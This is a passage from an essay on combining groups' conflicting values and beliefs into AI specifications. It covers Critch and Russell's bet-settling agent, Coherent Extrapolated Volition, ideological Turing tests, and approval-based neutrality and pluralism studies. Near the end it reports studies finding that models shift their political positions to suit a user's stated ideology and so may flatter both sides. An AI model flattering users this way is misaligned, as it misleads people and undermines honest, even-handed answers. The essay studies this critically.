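Each group's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so both endorse the objective. If both thought the two effects equally likely, each would expect −0.5 and reject it. No shared prediction could make the objective attractive to both groups, because their utilities add up to −1 whatever happens. Both groups would still support the objective in a survey, but that support might end when the first usage figures came out.

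People can also agree on a procedure for this reason. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all back a two-thirds voting rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Opposed groups could support a public vote on a constitution for an AI for the same reason.

Mongin's definition may reject too many agreements. In Rawls's overlapping consensus, a religious believer and a follower of Kant support the same liberties for different reasons, but both could be right about what those liberties will do. The groups in the table hold beliefs that can't both be true. To separate these cases, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a narrower test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They count an agreement only if there is a belief that would justify it for everyone if they all held it. They argue that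 tastes can't be mistaken, but when two people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them is probably wrong. The duel and the new objective both fail this test, while religious toleration could pass.

A developer can approximate the test by asking each group what it expects an objective to do, and whether it would still support the objective if the other side's prediction came true. People who say yes have a reason for supporting the objective that doesn't depend on their own prediction being right.

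Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler repair Harsanyi's theorem in a similar way. They apply the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Society's utilities must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities must be a weighted sum of individual probabilities. If group A has 60% of the weight in both sums, the planner thinks there is a 56% chance that more users will have abortions. The new objective's expected utility is then about −0.46, so the planner rejects an objective that everyone supports.

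The repair makes the planner less faithful to the groups, because it acts on a probability of 56% that neither group believes. Averaging can also discard information. In Mongin's example, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones. Someone asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. A person who has drawn a white ball will think this unlikely, since the other ball is probably black. If both call it unlikely, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even, and they are both wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even the restricted Pareto principle can make society follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. Groups should therefore exchange evidence before a developer records their beliefs.

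### An agent that settles bets between its principals

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) keep the Pareto principle and work out what it requires of an AI. They consider an agent that serves two principals (people or groups) with different values and beliefs. The principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, one where no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Each principal judges the policies by its own beliefs.

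In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the colour.

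A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this bet, because it does the same thing whatever the cake's colour. It gives Bob the cake if Alice has less than a third of the weight, gives Alice the cake if she has more than two-thirds, and splits it if her weight is in between. For the bet to work, the weights have to change when the robot sees the cake.

Critch and Russell prove that this holds generally. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

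*w*_A × P_A(*h*) × E_A(*u*_A) + *w*_B × P_B(*h*) × E_B(*u*_B)

Here *h* is what the agent has observed so far, and P_A(*h*) is the probability that principal A's original beliefs gave to those observations, given the agent's actions. E_A(*u*_A) is A's expected utility for the action, worked out from A's own beliefs after taking the observations into account. After a new observation *o*, the weights therefore change as follows:

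new *w*_A = *w*_A P_A(*o*) / [*w*_A P_A(*o*) + *w*_B P_B(*o*)]

The formula has the same form as Bayes's rule for updating beliefs, but it updates how much each principal's wishes count. If both principals always make the same predictions, the weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

Suppose the agent from the booking example starts with a weight of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Each year it observes whether the number of abortions in the country fell, and it is too small to affect that number itself. Group A thinks the probability of a fall is 40% each year, regardless of what happened the year before, and group B thinks it is 60%. The number falls in the first year, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for group A and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for group B. These rescale to weights of 0.5 each. The number falls again in the second year, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 ×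 0.6 = 0.30, or weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The table applies these weights to the utilities used earlier for booking the abortion, refusing all help, and giving only medical information.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Book | Refuse | Inform | Agent's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Book |
| After one fall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Inform |
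| After two falls | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Refuse |

Within two years the agent goes from booking every abortion to refusing all help. Neither group thinks the national figures affect whether booking is right. The figures matter only because the groups predicted them differently.

### Whether the losing side would call the objective faithful

Group A could hardly say that the developer had misdescribed its values, and it agreed to the plan in advance. But it would have good reason to deny that an agent which refuses all help still represents it, because its members were wrong about a statistic and have not changed their minds about what a pregnant woman is entitled to. If the figures had favoured group A, members of group B could say the same. People with a protected value would object to the plan from the start, because it makes a prohibition depend on a forecast.

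Critch and Russell, who recognise part of the problem, hope that making the implicit bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties "remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets were settled. A side that would rewrite the objective as soon as it lost its bet has agreed only to a modus vivendi.

The cake bet also fails the test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Alice and Bob each expect 27, but the winner will get 30 and the loser nothing, whereas splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total. If they agreed about the colour, at least one would refuse the bet. Critch and Russell are mainly interested in what would persuade rivals, such as two nations, to share a powerful AI instead of racing to build their own. An agreement attractive to both sides may be valuable for that purpose even if one side is mistaken, but it is a weaker basis for telling the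 public that an objective is fair to everyone.

The theorem also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Large groups rarely meet this condition and often misjudge each other badly.

Some beliefs can't be tested by anything the agent will observe, such as the belief that a fetus has a soul or that God will judge those who help with an abortion. If the groups differ only on such beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation, so the weights never change. Each group's untestable beliefs still affect its expected utilities, so a group that expects divine punishment for booking will give booking a very low value for as long as the agent runs. Nobody loses influence for holding such a belief, which seems fair, but each group's influence then depends entirely on its starting weight, which the theorem doesn't specify.

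Most worldviews combine testable and untestable beliefs. A church that predicted social trends badly would lose influence over moral questions that those trends don't settle. If it were completely certain of a prophecy that failed, the formula would multiply its weight by zero, and no later success could restore it. A more calculating group could protect its influence by publicly adopting its opponents' forecasts on every testable question, so the formula would reward it for hiding part of its worldview.

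### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to correct people's mistakes before combining their wishes. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the first goal for an extremely powerful AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but not help him, so Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B.

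The AI would extend this reasoning to everyone by estimating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where these wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. A firm conviction held by 10% of people could cancel a weak and confused preference held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

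The idea is attractive for groups that disagree about facts. More knowledge would remove disagreements like the one about contraception advice, and it would remove spurious unanimity by correcting the mistaken predictions behind it. The idea also gives rivals less to fight over. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building such an AI, fear making a mistake, and ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. He would ignore advice to implement the Qur'an. The best advice he might accept is to extrapolate what all of humanity would want, and they should follow that advice themselves.

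However, the programmers accept this advice partly because they expect better-informed people to see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky worries that the programmers might look at the result and discover that "we'll all end up as atheists". Their agreement with him may be as spurious as the duellists'. It would be genuine only if each side wanted the AI to follow the better-informed view even if it turned out to be the other side's. Some religious and secular people have that humility, but a developer can't assume it.

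### Why a believer might reject the idealisation

A believer could object more specifically that the procedure may assume from the start that her faith is false. In Yudkowsky's own example, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy, and the extrapolation continues after he "realizes" that this worldview is "a myth". The AI treats Fred's loss of religion as an increase in knowledge. A Catholic who read this could reasonably expect the AI to treat her belief about the soul the same way.

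Yudkowsky replies that the procedure doesn't assume any doctrine to be false. If a sacred text really is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would recognise this, and the AI would act on it. If human moral judgement depends on something a machine can't model, such as an immortal soul, the extrapolation should fail harmlessly.

This reply works best for doctrines that evidence could confirm. Where no evidence can decide, someone has to choose what "knowing more" includes, and a standard that leaves out revelation already favours one side. Moral Graph Elicitation has the same difficulty with what counts as a "wiser" value. Some believers also think of faith as obedience or a gift, so they would regard a version of themselves that had reasoned its way out of faith as having fallen away and having no authority to speak for them. A community that keeps apart from the wider society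 to protect its way of life might reject the condition that people have "grown up farther together".

Yudkowsky classifies extrapolations by their "distance". At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the extrapolation, as Fred would about the diamond. At a medium distance, the person would need a long education first, and at a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. A group's adherents could recognise a short-distance extrapolation as a faithful statement of their commitments, but at greater distances they could only trust the procedure. Yudkowsky says that a human helper should not go beyond what a friend would readily accept, because people are too inclined to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He thought an AI would need different precautions.

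Those precautions might not reassure a minority. Yudkowsky accepts that the improved wishes of 80% of people could agree on excluding the other 20%, and he refuses to write a list of rights into the starting design because he might get some of them wrong. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. He also thinks the AI should not argue with people or display its reasoning. Members of a group that lost would therefore have to live with the result without hearing why their better-informed selves supposedly wanted it.

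Tarleton (2010), in a report also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defends the approach as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine. The system would instead discover what goals people would want on reflection. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to impose one theory, but people also disagree about what reflection should involve. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the proposal's main problems include the great difficulty of implementing it and the possibility that human values might not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost immediately. In a note in the essay, he explains that he had confused a starting procedure, which people's improved wishes could replace, with a description of a good future, and he withdrew his rules about coherence from the starting procedure.

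### A survey on leaving values to reflection

Some evidence suggests that the public likes the general idea. Before the release of ChatGPT, researchers surveyed 1,000 people in the United States about how to choose the instructions for a powerful AI. They described three systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. For each system, participants considered five sources of instructions:

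- whatever the company that made the AI wants
- what a wide range of people say they prefer
- the values of the people using the AI
- what those users would do if they had a very long time to think
- whatever the AI believes will have the best outcome for society, after considering many possibilities

The researchers asked how a company should design the AI and how much people would trust it. Participants in each of four trial runs misunderstood what the systems could do, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions after each run and used the fifth version for the full survey.

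Leaving the instructions to the company did very badly, especially on trust. Following the users' values was popular for the assistant but less so for the government adviser, whose decisions would affect everyone. Aiming for the best outcome for society did well for all three systems, and the options involving reflection generally did better than the others. The researchers were cautiously optimistic that people who disagree about particular moral questions could agree to let such a process decide them.

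The descriptions probably helped by presenting the assistant as "extremely wise", smarter than the smartest people and neither good nor evil, so participants didn't have to consider whether it might reason badly or share its makers' prejudices. Also, in the most consistently popular option, the AI judges what is best for society rather than working out what people themselves would want on reflection. This option may be a better fit for people who judge acts by their results than for people who believe that some acts are always wrong.

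The researchers compare the appeal of reflection to that of letting God settle a moral dispute, which religious believers of different denominations would all accept because each expects God to take their side. They offer this as a reason for hope, but it is also a clear case of spurious unanimity. One of the sample questions for the assistant was whether abortion is morally acceptable, but participants judged the process without seeing any answer the assistant might give. A follow-up survey could tell half of each group that the AI had concluded in their favour and the other half that it had concluded against them, then ask whether they still wanted it to decide.

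## Testing whether each side accepts the result

After finishing a specification, developers still have to find out whether the people it concerns accept it. A group can recognise its own view in a text and still reject the result, so developers need to test recognition and acceptance separately.

### The ideological Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to politics in a 2011 Econlib post. In his version, someone tries to pass for a supporter of a view they reject, and genuine supporters try to spot the impostor.

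Caplan, a libertarian, was responding to fellow economist Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan offered to join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who, like him, had PhDs in the social sciences. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. If the voters guessed at random, the impostor would get about a sixth of the votes.

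This is a good way to check whether a statement represents a group's views faithfully, because the group's members decide whether it passes without knowing who wrote it.

*Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* (Petrova, 2026) describes a written version of the test that Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford ran in the United Kingdom. They recruited 600 people with strong opinions on veganism, COVID-19 vaccines or Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give, then three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with each reason. A reason written for the other side passed if that side's supporters agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. The pass rate was 54% for vaccines, 64% for Brexit and 71% for veganism.

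Imitations that pass 54% of the time are doing roughly as well as genuine reasons, since about half of the genuine reasons would presumably fall below their own average.

Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols (2024), in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, got a similar result in the United States with data from 2019. They asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to one of the parties, and half of the writers had to pretend to belong to the other party. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and earned a bonus for spotting the fakes. They did no better than guessing, even when the statements were supposedly written by members of their own party. One statistical model classified about 70% correctly, so the fakes differed from the genuine statements in ways that readers missed.

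Both studies suggest that people understand their opponents fairly well, but also that a short written test is too easy. Most Americans know which party opposes abortion and can write 100 words on the subject. An AI could also pass by repeating familiar points and leaving out the commitment that adherents would least like to lose. Caplan's hour of questions would be much harder to pass.

### Testing an AI's account of a worldview

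A developer could run the test on an AI's account of the case against abortion as follows:

1. Ask opponents of abortion to explain their view in 200 words.
2. Have the AI write an explanation of the same length.
3. Show the mixed explanations to other opponents of abortion, who guess which ones came from an outsider and say what is wrong or missing.
4. Let these judges question the authors, for example about whether someone with this view could give a friend the address of a clinic.

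The AI passes if the judges suspect it no more often than they suspect the genuine authors. The developer would then repeat the test with supporters of access.

A drafted principle needs a slightly different test, because nobody would mistake it for a personal statement. Adherents could compare the developer's wording with ones written by other adherents, again without knowing the source. Opponents of abortion might prefer "do not help end a human life" to "respect religious objections to abortion", since some of them are not religious and others would say their objection is not only religious.

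Published experiments with language models come close to this design but don't fully carry it out. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) tested how well models could imitate one person using that person's data. Five strangers chose the best imitations at least as often as the real replies, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Twelve judges is a very small sample, but the result suggests that it matters who judges. Someone who ticks "Catholic" on a form may accept an account of Catholic teaching that a priest or a lifelong parishioner would reject.

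Other studies don't test whether a group accepts what is written on its behalf. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, trained an open model on heated Reddit discussions to write comments in line with an ideology. Such comments could seem genuine and still misrepresent the quieter majority who hold the view. Tappin and Tsakiris (2025) had GPT-4 write messages in the voice of US parties and found that they persuaded people about as well as messages by human experts. That doesn't show whether party members would recognise the messages as their own.

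*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest relevant source. As part of a wider study, the researchers had GPT 5.4 argue each side of 20 US political issues and asked people on that side to rate the arguments. Average approval was about 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". Some of those who liked an argument said that it reflected their perspective accurately or put it better than they could. But the raters knew that an AI had written the arguments, and they had no human arguments to compare them with.

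Using language models as the judges could save money, but they may understate how much the groups disagree. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared models with people who had rated the accuracy of news headlines. People gave higher ratings to headlines that suited their politics. GPT 5.2 reproduced 86% of this gap and Gemma 36%. Llama's ratings didn't vary with political alignment, so a developer who used it to stand in for both groups might conclude that they agreed.

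### Maximum equal approval

The other test is whether each side accepts an answer that also serves its opponents. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) starts by rejecting two simpler standards. A model trained to have no effect on how people intend to vote would have to hide or argue against any fact that might change someone's mind. Requiring only accuracy doesn't work either, because a model can deceive people by choosing which true statements to include.

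He proposes to define neutrality by approval instead. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval that each side gives the answer. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Maximum equal approval is the answer

*y*\* = arg min *f*(*s*₁(*x*, *y*), *s*₂(*x*, *y*)), for *y* in *P*(*x*)

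where *f* measures the imbalance between the sides and "arg min" means the answer that makes it smallest. Stray and colleagues use the simplest measure, the difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the frontier, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

To test the definition, they built a dataset called PARETO. For each of the 20 issues, they chose one survey question that divides Americans, such as whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases. A participant's answer to that question determined her side, regardless of her party. They also took ten questions per issue from Reddit, ranging from neutral to angry on either side. Five models gave their usual answers to each Reddit question. GPT 5.4 also argued each side and wrote a balanced answer, which gave both arguments equal space and ended with the trade-offs between them.

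The 7,434 participants each saw one answer on each of four issues. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows the average approval from each side and the number of issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues (of 20) |
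|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT 5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

Each side rated balanced answers only 0.06 lower than an argument for its own position, and every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. But these figures are average ratings, not the percentage of people who approved, so a score of 0.68 means the average reaction was between neutral and "agree".

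On average, the two sides liked Grok's usual answers almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answers, so Grok rarely reached the frontier. The average also hides differences between issues, since Grok's answers pleased the liberal side more on abortion and the conservative side more on deportation. For someone who cares mainly about abortion, a lean toward her side on deportation doesn't make up for a lean against it on abortion.

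The rule can reward a group for being hard to please, a weakness that doesn't show up in Grok's case. Suppose conservatives rated every answer 0.15 lower, either as a tactic or because they trusted AI less. The balanced answer would then score 0.53 and 0.69, a gap of 0.16. The conservative argument would score 0.59 and 0.48, a gap of 0.11, so the rule would choose it for everyone. Under the maximin rule, the balanced answer would still win. Stray and colleagues found that both rules gave similar results on their data, but a developer who plans to use one repeatedly should probably prefer maximin.

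### People who reject a balanced answer

The averages hide large differences between issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they read a balanced answer instead of one that argued their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. The balanced answers gave both sides equal space, so Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of any answer that includes the other side.

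Participants' comments support this. One who read a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin". Only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were very low, which is about 150 ratings if the answers were spread evenly among participants. About a tenth of these came with a complaint of false balance. Participants who disliked an answer, balanced or not, sometimes objected that the AI had applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral question, which they found dehumanising.

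The format of the balanced answers may have caused some of this. Their last paragraph summarised the trade-offs in the debate, which someone with a protected value may see as a taboo trade-off. An opponent of abortion might tolerate a fair summary of her opponents' case and still object to a conclusion that weighs a human life against other considerations. Researchers could test this by removing the last paragraph for half of the readers. Whether or not people are right to refuse a two-sided answer, 26% is a large loss for a developer who hopes that both groups will use the same assistant.

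Agreement that an answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average when people read a balanced answer instead of an argument for their own side. One hopeful explanation is that people dislike hearing from their opponents but accept that it is fair. Another is that people may be using "fair" to mean little more than "good", since they considered a one-sided argument in their favour about as fair as a balanced answer.

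Ratings on all seven statements rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that they had measured one stable attitude, and they are pleased that approval goes with trust and with willingness to use the AI again. But if people give much the same rating whether they are asked about fairness, approval or the inclusion of their own view, a developer can't tell from the survey whether they endorse an answer or only accept it as fair.

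### Counting viewpoints and measuring slant

Two sides are too few for some disputes. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how many viewpoints an answer represents. Their name for the measure, OvertonScore, comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people in a society consider reasonable. For each question,

coverage = viewpoints that the answer represents / all viewpoints in the window

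and the OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions.

The researchers surveyed 1,208 Americans on 60 questions. Each participant wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other people's views. The researchers used these votes to sort people into groups, much as Polis does. They counted a viewpoint as represented if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. On gun control, they found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only supporters of stricter laws and people with one mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33, although those two groups make up about two-thirds of the public. Weighting by group size would raise the score to 0.66.

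The eight models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Even combining the best answers from all eight would leave about 31% of viewpoints unrepresented. These results look far worse than PARETO's, probably in part because the studies use different thresholds. A rating of 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75 on the scale that Stray and colleagues use, so a group that gave an answer 0.68 would count as unrepresented. The two surveys also asked different questions, so their results can't be compared exactly.

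A model could increase its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the viewpoints in an answer that people hold or consider defensible. If the public holds six viewpoints and an answer lists ten, including five of those six, its coverage is 5/6 but its validity is 5/10. Stray and colleagues add that longer answers are harder to read, and that including one group's view may lower another group's approval.

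Researchers have begun to use coverage in training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its models with a judge model that predicts how well an answer would represent each participant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that such predictions ranked models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.88. The predictions are good enough to compare drafts of a model, but they aren't evidence that any group has accepted one.

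A third approach is to ask people which party an answer favours. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans this about answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They considered Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

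An answer that seems unslanted may still satisfy nobody. A refusal favours neither side, but refusals probably made the publicly trained model in *Collective Constitutional AI* less representative of every political group. A vague centrist answer can also seem neutral while leaving out most of what people believe. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted (*r* = −0.41), but they compared only seven models, so this could be chance.

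### The US neutrality order and developers' own tests

These differences between measures began to matter in practice in July 2025, when the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objected that the administration had not yet offered guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias or how to avoid government censorship. He thought this left technology executives to decide the political direction of their models. Stray and colleagues report that companies responded to the order by tuning their models against various neutrality tests.

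The choice of test could determine which models comply. Suppose an official required only that both sides approve equally on average. In the PARETO results, conservatives gave both GPT's and Grok's usual answers 0.60, while liberals gave GPT's 0.72 and Grok's 0.61. Grok would meet the requirement and GPT would not, even though liberals preferred GPT and conservatives rated the two equally. Also requiring answers to be on the Pareto frontier would avoid this mistake.

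Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each published evaluations of their models' political neutrality. Meta said it wanted Llama 4 to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring some views over others. Evaluators can test for this by sending a model matching requests, such as one for an essay against abortion and one for an essay supporting access to it, and comparing the results. The comparison can reveal unequal treatment that a survey about single answers would miss, such as when the model fills only one of the essays with caveats.

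Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' evaluations for considering only the divide between US liberals and conservatives, not using human raters, and not rigorously defining terms such as "bias" and "neutral". The PARETO data support the first criticism, since most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. The lack of human raters matters most here, because without them a company can establish that two essays are equally long, polite and well argued, but not that either group accepts the model that wrote them.

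### From single answers to a whole specification

The evidence for acceptance comes mostly from Americans paid to rate single answers. Stray and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They filled their quotas of liberals and moderates within days, but had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3 to recruit enough conservatives. People who want nothing to do with AI, or who find such surveys offensive, are unlikely to have joined however much they were offered. If the answers and the two sides were evenly distributed, only about 90 people on each side rated the balanced answers on a given issue. To test acceptance properly, a developer would have to recruit committed people through churches and campaign groups on both sides.

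Participants also rated answers to a question someone else had asked, whereas in ordinary use a model responds to clues about the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries and found that their positions shifted with the user's terminology, assumptions and stated ideology. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints when they had information about the user's beliefs. Opponents and supporters of abortion access could therefore both be satisfied with an assistant because it flatters them. A better test would show each group the assistant's conversations with the opposing group.

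Bell and colleagues found that people judged complete constitutions differently from single principles, so participants would need to read the full specification, along with examples of how a model applies it in the hardest cases. Researchers should ask whether the specification describes the participant's view correctly, whether she would have chosen it, and whether she can accept it as fair. Because people tend to give the same rating to everything, each question should require a decision. For example, a participant could correct the passage about her own side, then vote on whether to adopt the document with the passage about her opponents unchanged.

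Testing an agent's actions would be harder than testing written answers, which can present both views, because an agent can't both book an abortion and refuse to. Researchers could randomly assign participants from each group to read a record of the agent helping someone else, in which it books the procedure, refuses, or gives medical information and leaves the booking to the user. They should report how many people on each side found each action intolerable, as well as the average rating.

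To test whether acceptance lasts, researchers could also return to the same people after several months, once the agent had made decisions that went against them, and ask whether they still accepted the rule. They could also test directly whether the agreement was only a modus vivendi. For example, two rival student societies could agree on a specification for a shared assistant, and researchers would then let one of them, chosen at random, rewrite it. If that society left its opponents' passages alone, this would be much stronger evidence of acceptance than a high rating.

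## Groups that reject the question

Developers can only test acceptance among people who agree to take part, and people refuse for different reasons. An opponent of abortion may object to hearing the case for it, to the company that is asking, to the AI itself, or to the idea that one society should make room for several answers. A developer needs to know which objection she has, because better wording won't satisfy someone who thinks the company has no right to ask.

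### Refusing to present both sides

Some people believe that presenting two sides already concedes the issue. In *Denying the Holocaust* (1993), the historian Deborah Lipstadt describes turning down a television producer who wanted her to debate Holocaust deniers. She thought that appearing with them would make denial look like a respectable opinion. The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe similarly wrote in 1958 that she did not want to argue with anyone who thought it an open question whether a court might execute an innocent person, and that such a person "shows a corrupt mind".

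In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a model trained to present a range of views may create a false balance between them. They suggest that it could also state how much support or certainty each view has, although models at the time did this badly. This would help with Lipstadt's objection, since the evidence against Holocaust denial is overwhelming, but not with Anscombe's. Someone who believes that an act is murder will not object to it any less on learning that 60% of the public disagrees.

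If an assistant left out the other side for anyone who refused to hear it, supporters of abortion access could demand the same treatment, and so could the participant who denied that there were two sides to school vouchers. Every group would then have a reason to refuse debate. A developer can still avoid adding to the offence by having the assistant report that many people support access to abortion, and why, without calling their position reasonable. Calling it reasonable is a separate claim, and probably the one that Anscombe would have found intolerable.

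### Refusing the company that asks

Other people reject the asker's authority. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which public involvement makes a project look legitimate without giving the public any real influence. They note that international development agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes, and that designers use it when they expect the public to resist a product. Someone an AI company invites to help write a constitution could reasonably suspect the same motive, since the company has usually decided to build the model before it asks how the model should behave.

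Sloane and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation. Participation as work includes labeling images or correcting a system's mistakes, often without pay or even knowing it. In participation as consultation, designers ask for people's views during a short project. Participation as justice is a long partnership in which communities share knowledge and control. Most methods for writing AI specifications are consultations, including the public votes and deliberative polls.

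Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, paying people and letting them opt out. They doubt that a company can achieve the third form of participation, because it makes money by spreading one product far beyond the community that helped to design it. This criticism applies to a constitution that a thousand Americans helped to write for a model used worldwide. Asking those Americans was not worthless, since their principles changed the model's behaviour, but users elsewhere have not consented to anything.

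Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, refused to sell them to outside technology companies and built its own speech recognition tools. It objected to someone else owning the technology, not to the technology itself, so a more representative survey would not have addressed its objection.

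Pope Leo XIV raised a related objection in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that he presented on 25 May 2026. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, he does not reject the technology but wants it "disarmed", meaning freed from the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. A Catholic who follows this reasoning could agree with every sentence of an AI constitution and still deny that the company was entitled to impose it. Anthropic's talks with clergy don't resolve this objection, because the company still makes the decision. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz suggests in the same article that people should judge such companies by their actions and business incentives instead of trying to work out whether they are sincere.

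Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that distrust is a reason to involve the public more. He reports that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, which Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, credits to new ways of consulting citizens. Much else changed in those years, including the party in power, so the figures are weak evidence that consultation raised trust. Rose's argument is still plausible for people whose distrust of AI companies comes from not being listened to. But if people deny that a company has the right to decide, only a transfer of power, such as a right to block decisions, would answer their objection.

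### Refusing the machine

A person may also object to giving a machine values. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, says that only human beings are truly moral agents. Someone who accepts this might dislike a constitution that describes an AI's character, but not object to a list of operating rules for a tool. Describing the AI as a tool could resolve her objection to the document, but it would not change what happens when an AI agent books an abortion.

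Others want some systems not to be built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter whose signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. By late July 2026 the letter had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

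The signatories disagree about much. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) describes an unusual group of supporters. The Future of Life Institute was surprised that Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, had signed the same letter as Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* also lists five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders among the signatories.

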